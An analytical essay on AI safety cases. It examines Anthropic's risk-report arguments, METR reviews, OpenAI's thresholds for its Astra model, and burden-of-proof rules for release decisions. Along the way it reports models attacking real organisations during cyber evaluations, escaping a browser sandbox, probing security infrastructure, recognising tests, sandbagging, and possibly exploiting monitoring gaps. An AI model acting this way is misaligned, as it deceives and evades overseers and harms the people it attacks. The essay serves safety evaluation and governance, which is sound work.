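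The probability of known misalignment is high, because Anthropic has seen examples, and the low rating comes from the other two factors. For unknown pervasive misalignment, Anthropic gives no separate rating of the harm and claims only that mitigation is "somewhat likely", so this part of the argument depends almost entirely on Claim 3. thezvi rejects even the modest claim about mitigation (Claim 6), because the company is unlikely to have mitigated something it hasn't detected. He is right that the likelihood of mitigation has to be estimated assuming that detection has failed. But if "somewhat likely" means 60 per cent, dropping Claim 6 makes this part of the risk only two and a half times as large, whereas an error in Claim 3 could make it a hundred times as large.

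Claim 7 relies on a list of pathways that may be incomplete. Anthropic examined eight pathways and gave reasons why each is unlikely or would be caught. thezvi objects that Anthropic designed its defences with these pathways in mind, so success against them is a poor guide to the ones it didn't think of. He compares this with testing a model on questions it saw in training. He also points out that the list handles incidental harm badly. Anthropic's analysis concentrates on intentional harm, but he thinks most of the damage in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was incidental, including some corruption of OpenAI's own training process.

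A list of eight routes to catastrophe could still support a claim about unlisted routes if the eight were the easiest. Goemans and colleagues assume this about cyber attacks. The assumption would need its own argument here, because a model might find an unlisted route easier than any that people expected.

### How unlikely is "unlikely"?

Organisations that use these words regularly define them numerically, but their definitions differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "unlikely" for probabilities of up to 33 per cent and "very unlikely" for up to 10 per cent. American intelligence analysts use "unlikely" for 20 to 45 per cent and "very unlikely" for 5 to 20 per cent. On either scale, Claim 1 is compatible with a chance of nearly one in three that Anthropic's models have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic may well mean a much smaller chance, but a reader can't tell from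 the word.

The words matter more when the argument multiplies the probabilities they express. The table shows the risk from unknown pervasive misalignment under two readers' different interpretations of the same claims. All the figures are made up for illustration.

| | Cautious reader | Optimistic reader |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the misalignment ("very unlikely") | 5% | 0.1% |
| Chance that it leads to a catastrophe if nobody intervenes | 10% | 1% |
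| Chance that nobody prevents it (mitigation "somewhat likely") | 40% | 40% |
| Risk of catastrophe | 1 in 500 | 1 in 250,000 |

These results differ by a factor of 500, even though both readers could accept every one of Anthropic's claims about this kind of misalignment. Both results are far above Buhl and colleagues' illustrative tolerance of one in ten million per year. That comparison is rough, because Anthropic rates expected harm and doesn't use this tolerance, but it shows that "very unlikely" is much too vague to establish that a system meets such a tolerance.

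The same difficulty affects the positive argument in Claim 5, which has four steps: a misaligned model would make many attempts, many of those would happen where Anthropic monitors, Anthropic would detect at least one, and it would then prevent the harm. If each step is 90 per cent likely given the ones before it, all four together are about 66 per cent likely. That is roughly the lowest probability the climate panel calls "likely", and it leaves a one in three chance that the harm goes ahead.

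Stating these probabilities in words avoids false precision, since nobody has a sound method for calculating them and a figure such as 3.7 per cent would suggest that somebody did. But the vague wording also means that nobody can show the claims to be wrong. If a later investigation put the chance of covert capabilities at 15 per cent, Anthropic could say that this was what it had meant by "unlikely".

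### Can four weak arguments make a strong one?

Anthropic supports Claim 3, that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, with four further claims:

- **Experience (3.1).** Anthropic trained earlier and less capable models in similar ways and found no severe pervasive misalignment in them.
- **Experiments (3.2).** Researchers have produced pervasively misaligned models by training them to be so. Anthropic thinks this wouldn't happen by accident, and the resulting misbehaviour was easy to see.
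- **Training (3.3).** A model is highly unlikely to misbehave in use if nothing similar appeared while it was being trained.
- **Assessment (3.4).** Anthropic tested the models themselves, and severe pervasive misalignment would have had many opportunities to show up.

None of these lines of evidence is very strong alone. The experience comes from weaker models, so it may not predict how stronger ones behave. Misalignment that researchers create on purpose may be cruder than misalignment that develops by itself, and Anthropic says it has less confidence in this evidence since the Hugging Face attack. thezvi finds the claims about experiments and training hard for an outsider to evaluate.

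thezvi's main doubt is about the assessment. Anthropic holds that models' awareness of being tested only partly undermines it, but thezvi replies that awareness would undermine it much more if a model were dangerously misaligned. He is right to focus on that case, because an average model's behaviour in tests is little evidence of how well the tests would detect a dangerous one. He also worries that Anthropic knows in advance what it will measure and may end up training models to do well on it. Claude raised the same concern when Anthropic had it review the report.

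However, weak arguments can add up. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of severe pervasive misalignment before anyone examines the evidence, and each of the four lines of evidence would miss it half the time but never raise a false alarm. One reassuring result lowers the probability to 11 per cent. If the lines are independent, all four would miss the misalignment one time in 16, so four reassuring results lower the probability to 1.5 per cent.

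The result is much weaker if a single cause could make all four lines fail at once. In the table, each line still misses the misalignment half the time, and the rows differ only in how often a common cause makes all four miss it together. The figures are again illustrative.

| Chance that a common cause defeats all four lines | Probability of misalignment after four reassuring results |
|---|---|
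| 0% (the lines are independent) | 1.5% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 5.1% |
| 40% | 9.1% |
| 50% (the lines always fail together) | 11.1% |

In the last row, four lines of evidence are worth exactly as much as one.

Anthropic's four lines could all fail together if Claim 1 is false. A model with strong covert capabilities could look well-behaved in training and pass the assessment, and earlier models could have done the same. The experiments are the least vulnerable to this problem, because the researchers knew that those models were misaligned and could check whether the misalignment showed. But a model trained to misbehave openly is a weak test of whether anyone would catch one that hid its misbehaviour. The calculation in the top row, which assumes the lines are independent, is therefore too favourable to Anthropic, though nobody knows by how much.

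Claim 3 may still be justified as written. If "very unlikely" means a probability of up to 10 per cent, every row except the last qualifies. Four weak, overlapping arguments can support a conclusion this modest, but not a probability of one in 1,000. Even the independent calculation gives a much higher probability than that.

### What depends on Claim 1

Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false, and one of its listed concerns is that it may have misjudged covert capabilities. The evidence for Claim 1 is that in tests, models were bad at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions and at choosing when to misbehave. This is an inability argument, so it would fail for a model that was good enough at concealment.

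thezvi doubts the value of this evidence but thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now. One reason to agree is that skills usually improve by degrees. Before any model could hide its abilities perfectly, there would probably be models that tried and did it clumsily, and somebody would catch them. That is a reason to expect a warning, and it becomes weaker if capabilities jump between one model and the next.

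Even if Claim 1 is true, it isn't enough, because "we would have noticed" requires both that the model can't hide its misbehaviour and that somebody looks. Anthropic's models attacked real organisations in three incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, and thezvi points out that the company noticed only when it reviewed its records after the events at OpenAI. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported that Claude had never tried to conceal evidence of what it did. This supports Claim 1 but makes the delay more worrying, because Anthropic had overlooked behaviour that the models weren't hiding.

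The same assessment is relevant to Claim 2, on known misalignment. Anthropic judged the models' actions misaligned but narrow, because the models kept working on the exercise they had been given and sometimes tried to end it. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. However, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions after researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the targets were not simulated. Anthropic also published the Risk Report before reviewing the transcripts of another incident involving Mythos 5, so its claim about known misalignment left out some that those transcripts had already recorded.

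Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports further limitations that Anthropic lists. Models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and the methods for measuring this are imperfect. Models may also know more about how Anthropic monitors them than researchers believe, which would reduce confidence that they can't exploit the gaps. They may also hold back in tests of dangerous abilities, either on a person's instructions or of their own accord.

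Nearly all of these are reasons a search might miss something that is there, so they are doubts about the same premise and shouldn't be counted as independent. thezvi complains that Anthropic concedes points like these but leaves its conclusions unchanged. This is mostly fair, although the move from "very low" to "low" is a change, and he agrees with it.

### METR doubts the argument and accepts the conclusion

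According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the Risk Report's method but agreed that the risk was low. METR and others have given similar verdicts on Anthropic's earlier reports. Bowman and colleagues write that METR and an internal team both agreed with the level of risk stated in the pilot report but doubted some of its arguments and evidence.

Whether a model is safe enough and whether its safety case shows this are separate judgements. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, and a reviewer may have other reasons to believe it. For example, a reviewer might already be 97 per cent confident that a model is safe enough, from general knowledge of what such models can do. If the evidence in the safety case is only 1.2 times as probable if the model is safe enough as if it isn't, reading it raises the reviewer's confidence to 97.5 per cent. The reviewer can then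 truthfully report that the risk is probably low and that the safety case did very little to show it.

In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, the reviewers assessed the adequacy of the information separately from the rigour of the analysis. They thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly but could have analysed it further in places. A single overall mark would not have shown whether a weakness came from missing evidence or from bad reasoning about the available evidence.

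Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report also argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR was harsher about this argument. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." This finding is about the argument and leaves open whether the risk was high.

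The reviews also led to revisions. METR (2026) published both an original and an updated review of that section because it expected Anthropic to change the public version. METR (2026) had done the same for the report on Opus 4.6, reviewing the versions from 11 February and 3 March. Revising a safety case in response to criticism improves it, but readers then need to know which version a reviewer approved.

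METR's agreement that the risk is low is more reassuring than Anthropic's own opinion, because METR doesn't sell the models and, for several of these reviews, saw material that Anthropic withheld from the public. But if METR's reasons differ from Anthropic's, the safety case should include them so that others can criticise them. If the reasons are the same, METR's agreement adds less than it seems to. For example, a reviewer who believes the risk is low because nobody has caught a model hiding anything is also relying on Claim 1.

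The August report leaves the question undecided by the standard of a safety case. It gives several reasons to think the risk is low, and they may be persuasive. But it states no confidence level for its conclusion, there is no numerical tolerance to compare the conclusion with, and the premise that supports most of it is only "unlikely" to be false.

### OpenAI's thresholds

Under its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, OpenAI first asks whether a model has reached a level of dangerous capability called "High" or "Critical". It doesn't deploy a model that has reached High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects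 them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

For a model above the threshold, the burden of proof is on OpenAI, because "sufficiently minimized" is a claim that needs support. But the phrase is no more precise than "low", and OpenAI both makes the claim and decides whether it is good enough.

A model that nobody has shown to be above the threshold is treated differently. If safeguards apply only once a model reaches a certain capability level, a model of uncertain ability is exempt by default. The burden of proof then falls on whoever thinks the model is dangerous, even though the policy puts it on the developer at the next stage. A weak search for dangerous capabilities would keep a model in the less demanding category.

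OpenAI avoided this result in August 2026, when it required its strictest security safeguards for work involving its Astra models because it had determined that they "may have" a critical level of cyber capability. It did not formally place Astra at the Critical level until 1 September. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its safety rules, which it considered outdated.

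Like OpenAI with Astra, Anthropic had accepted the obligations that go with a dangerous capability without first establishing that its models had it. Its 2025 policy called for an "affirmative case" about misalignment once a model could automate enough AI research, so a model that hadn't clearly reached that level didn't need one. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic committed to writing such reports for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments" of whether a model had crossed the threshold.

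## What to decide and write when safety is neither shown nor refuted

A developer still has to decide whether to release a system when the evidence shows neither that it is safe nor that it is unsafe. That decision depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do, as well as on the evidence. A company might reasonably release an untested recipe app, but not an AI model that might help somebody attack a power grid, even if it knew equally little about both. A company with a good reason to release a system whose safety is undecided should give that reason without calling the system safe.

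### How likely can danger be before release is wrong?

Suppose that releasing an unsafe system costs H, withholding a safe one costs B, and the two correct decisions cost nothing. If *p* is the probability that the system is unsafe, releasing it has an expected cost of *p*H and withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)B. Releasing is better when

*p*H < (1 − *p*)B, or *p* < B / (B + H)

If releasing an unsafe system is 99 times as bad as withholding a safe one (B = 1, H = 99), the developer should release only if the probability of danger is below 1 per cent.

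We can also use the formula to check a confidence standard. Requiring 95 per cent confidence means accepting up to a 5 per cent chance of danger, which is right only if H is 19 times B. That ratio may be reasonable for many products, but it seems too low for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people.

The answer also depends on whose losses count. A company that would bear only a tenth of the harm might put H at 9.9 and accept a 9 per cent chance of danger. This is a good reason for someone other than the company to set the threshold.

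### When the probability could be almost anything

People can often give only a wide range for the probability that an undecided system is unsafe. Suppose the evidence is compatible with 0.2 to 20 per cent. At 0.2 per cent, the expected loss is about 0.2 from releasing and about 1 from withholding, so the developer should release. At 20 per cent, the losses are 19.8 and 0.8, so the developer should withhold. The formula gives no answer for the whole range.

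One response is to act on the worst case and withhold the system. In this example, the loss from withholding is 0.8 greater than the loss from releasing if the true figure is 0.2 per cent, but the loss from releasing is 19 greater if it is 20 per cent. Someone who averages the two figures needs to give the higher one a weight of only about 4 per cent for the average to reach the threshold. The drawback of worst-case reasoning is that the decision depends on the most pessimistic figure anyone can defend, and with a new technology somebody can nearly always defend a high one.

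Another response is to gather more evidence. If two independent searches, each with a sensitivity of 80 per cent, found nothing, the top of the range would fall from 20 to just under 1 per cent, and release would then be the better choice across the whole range. But more searches of the same kind help little if that kind of search may be unable to detect the danger.

We can also estimate how much delay the searches are worth. If the probability of danger is 5 per cent, withholding the system for good has an expected loss of 0.95. Running both searches and releasing only if they find nothing has an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.04 × 99, or about 0.2. The searches are therefore worth doing if the loss from delay is less than about 0.75, which is three quarters of the loss from never releasing a safe system.

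A developer can also release the system in stages. Releasing it to 1 per cent of users doesn't change the threshold if this cuts the benefit and the possible harm in the same proportion. A staged release raises the threshold if the first users can get much of the benefit but do little harm. For example, if a group of vetted security teams would get 30 per cent of the benefit and could cause 1 per cent of the harm, then B is 0.3, H is 0.99 and the threshold is 23 per cent, which is above the entire range.

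Each stage also provides evidence for the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a process in which models move from isolated research environments to use by staff and then by the public, with a safety review before each move. Stages are much less useful if the first failure could be catastrophic, or if the danger appears only when millions of people use the system.

Finally, the developer can add safeguards. To justify a general release even at a 20 per cent probability of danger, the safeguards would have to cut H by about 96 per cent, from 99 to less than 4. The claim that they do so is a new premise and needs its own evidence.

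### Rules for who has to prove what

British employers must protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable" under the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. Courts have read this to mean that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Once prosecutors show that an employer exposed people to a risk, the employer must prove that it couldn't reasonably have done more.

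This rule works even when nobody can estimate the risk accurately, because a court can ask which precautions were available and what they would have cost. But an employer could take every reasonable precaution and still have a dangerous system. The Ministry of Defence therefore also sets an upper limit on risk.

American drug law has shifted the burden of proof over time. In 1937 a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the following year Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But approval was automatic after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Nobody had yet shown that thalidomide harmed unborn children, but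 it turned out to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked.

For dietary supplements, Congress put the burden of proof on the government in 1994. The FDA proposed restrictions on supplements containing the stimulant ephedra in 1997, but didn't ban them until 2004.

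Automatic deadlines have reappeared in proposals for AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework that would require CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. Under this framework, CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could release a model if the evaluation wasn't finished by a deadline. A model that CAISI had too few staff to examine could therefore reach the public, just like one that CAISI had examined and found nothing wrong with.

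The term "precautionary principle" refers to several rules of different strength. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. They did not specify who has to prove what. In 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and activists went further in the Wingspread Statement, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

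The main objection is that withholding something also has risks. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle would forbid every option, including doing nothing. For example, delaying a new medicine protects patients from its side effects but leaves them with the disease. This is a good objection to rules that count only the harm from acting, but it doesn't refute the threshold B / (B + H), which counts both kinds of harm and still requires strong evidence of safety when H is much larger than B.

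People can still disagree about how large B is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that stopping AI development would be undesirable because the world would lose great benefits and authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He still wants companies to slow down. His argument is a reason to think B is large for a permanent stop, but B could be much smaller for a delay of a few weeks.

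### Acting on "cannot rule out"

AI companies have sometimes applied stronger safeguards without proof that a model needed them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the next level of protection, called ASL-3, although it hadn't established whether the model's abilities required it. Anthropic explained that its policy required stronger safeguards both for models that had reached a capability threshold and for models it had not yet determined to be far enough below one.

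OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* reports that the company has similarly treated models as having crossed a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. In June 2025, OpenAI set out extra safeguards for biology as its models approached the High threshold.

The clearest example is OpenAI's Astra model. On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model has such capabilities if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and monitored everything the model did as an agent. It also told Axios that it would slow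 Astra's development until it had the right safeguards (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

By 1 September, further tests had convinced OpenAI that Astra did have critical capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100 per cent on a test of exploiting known flaws. Astra might have learned about those flaws in training, so OpenAI also tested it on 20 that had become public more recently. Astra did well on these too, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while doing so. In another test, it broke out of a well-protected web browser and ran commands on the computer. If OpenAI had waited for this evidence before acting, it would have kept working on Astra under weaker controls for another 25 days.

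The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August OpenAI paused some of the work on Astra and continued the rest under stricter controls. That response was sensible, but it is unclear whether the requirement to halt applied to a model that only *might* be Critical. A policy should state whether "cannot rule out" triggers all of a threshold's obligations or only some.

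Once a developer treats a model as dangerous, the safety case also depends on its safeguards. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. In tests that attempted to bypass its refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past Astra's refusals, so OpenAI also relies on separate systems that detect misuse. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding security infrastructure 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but it is another case of testing that did not find dangerous behaviour, and its value depends on whether Astra behaves the same way outside a test.

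### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

From 2023, Anthropic had a policy of pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. On 24 February 2026, it adopted a new version that dropped the pledge to pause. The new version separates the safeguards Anthropic will adopt regardless of its competitors from stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. It didn't weaken any safeguards already in place.

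Anthropic (2026) explained this partly by saying that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous too, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

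Anthropic called the situation where safety is neither shown nor refuted a "zone of ambiguity", which matches the verdict "undecided". The company added safeguards to its own models in response, but found that its uncertainty was a weak argument for getting governments and other companies to act. Anthropic treated doubt about a threshold as a reason for caution, while people who wanted restrictions outside the company had to show that the models were dangerous.

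A developer with the burden of proof should be more cautious when it can't tell how dangerous a model is, so ambiguity isn't a good reason to drop a pledge to pause. Competition is a stronger reason. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that stopping training wouldn't help anyone, according to Futurism. In terms of the formula, Anthropic is claiming that B is large and that much of H would happen anyway. This premise may be true, but it is uncertain, and a company that profits from releasing models has an interest in believing it. Each competitor can also use the same argument to justify a release it wouldn't want if the others held back.

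Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, mention another reason for the change. Reaching a threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had reached one. They also point out that the old pledge was weaker than many people thought, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones.

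Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, at first worried mainly that Anthropic would become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also thought a pause would have been a credible warning to the world, while a report that admits high risk but defends a release would get much less attention. They became more positive after studying the policy, partly because it requires regular risk reports. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave a promise in place that it wouldn't follow. But they note that Anthropic still largely judges its own progress.

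thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is harsher. He objects that nothing in the policy has to stop an unsafe release, and that Anthropic promises to make a good argument but also decides what counts as one. He is right that this makes the promise weak, because a company under pressure to release a model can usually find an argument that satisfies itself. He also worries that Anthropic will no longer be prepared to pause if it needs to.

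In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and in November it did. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, although no incident had forced it to. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. This shows that the company can slow down without a pledge. But nobody outside could have counted on it to do so, and a six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause that the old policy could have required.

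Anthropic and OpenAI both now want rules that would also bind their competitors, but their proposals could place the burden of proof differently. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers should have to show how they had mitigated catastrophic risks. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that the government should be able to block models that "pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm". If the government had to prove that a model posed such a risk, developers could release undecided models. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports a stricter proposal, in which developers would demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. Developers would then have to delay undecided systems.

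### When "not shown unsafe" is good enough

It is sometimes right to release a system because nobody has shown it to be unsafe. If the two possible mistakes are about equally bad, as with a spell-checker, the threshold is 50 per cent and demanding a safety case would be unreasonable. Release can also be reasonable if the operator can notice harm early and reverse it, which makes H smaller. A harmful delay makes B larger, so a dying patient with no other treatment may sensibly take a drug that nobody has proved safe. A sensitive search that found nothing also supports release, because it makes *p* smaller.

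But the developer usually judges whether these conditions hold, and it also profits from the release. Some harms that seem reversible are not, since a company can withdraw a model from its own website but can't recover a stolen copy or make people forget instructions for a weapon.

Small risks also add up over many releases. If each of 50 models has an independent 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one is dangerous is about 39 per cent. A society may be able to accept that risk if it can repair the harm, but not if a single dangerous model could cause a catastrophe.

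For systems that could cause a catastrophe, the burden of proof should therefore stay with the developer. A costly delay may be a reason to search for evidence faster or release the system to a few trusted users, but it isn't evidence that the system is safe.

### How to word the conclusion

Suppose a developer writes, "Extensive testing found no evidence that Model M poses an unacceptable cyber risk." A reader can't tell what risk would be unacceptable, how likely the tests were to find it, or whether the developer thinks the model is safe.

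A better conclusion would include answers to these questions and the conditions under which it stops being valid. Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers explain how confident they are in each claim and in the conclusion. OpenAI plans to record the foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its justification for accepting a risk.

The table rewrites the vague sentence. It is an illustration, and the model and all the figures are made up.

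| Part of the conclusion | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Verdict | We have not shown that Model M is safe enough for general release, and we have not shown that it is unsafe. |
| Tolerance | The probability that the model enables an attack that cuts off power to 100,000 people must be below 1 in 10,000 per year. |
| Confidence | We are about 92 per cent confident that the risk is below this tolerance. Before testing, we decided to require 99 per cent. |
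| Premises that carry most weight | Before testing, there was a 20 per cent chance that the model had the dangerous capability. There is an 80 per cent chance that our search was able to detect it, and in that case the search would have found it four times out of five. Without this capability, the model's risk is below the tolerance. |
| Unresolved doubts | The model may have recognised our exercises as tests. We have not tried training it further on examples of attacks. |
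| What would overturn the verdict | We will treat the model as unsafe if any team gets it to reach the pass mark and our experts confirm that this skill would work in a real attack. We will treat it as safe enough if new evidence raises our confidence to 99 per cent. |
| Expiry | This conclusion expires on 31 March 2027, or as soon as we give the model new tools or let users train it further. |

The decision belongs in a separate statement with its own reasons. For example, the developer could write, "We will give Model M to 200 vetted security teams for three months, because they can get much of the benefit and do little of the harm. We will not release it to the public during that time."

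A reader who disagrees with a premise can then work out how much the disagreement changes the conclusion. For instance, if there were only a 50 per cent chance that the search was able to detect the capability, the developer's confidence would drop from 92 to 87 per cent.
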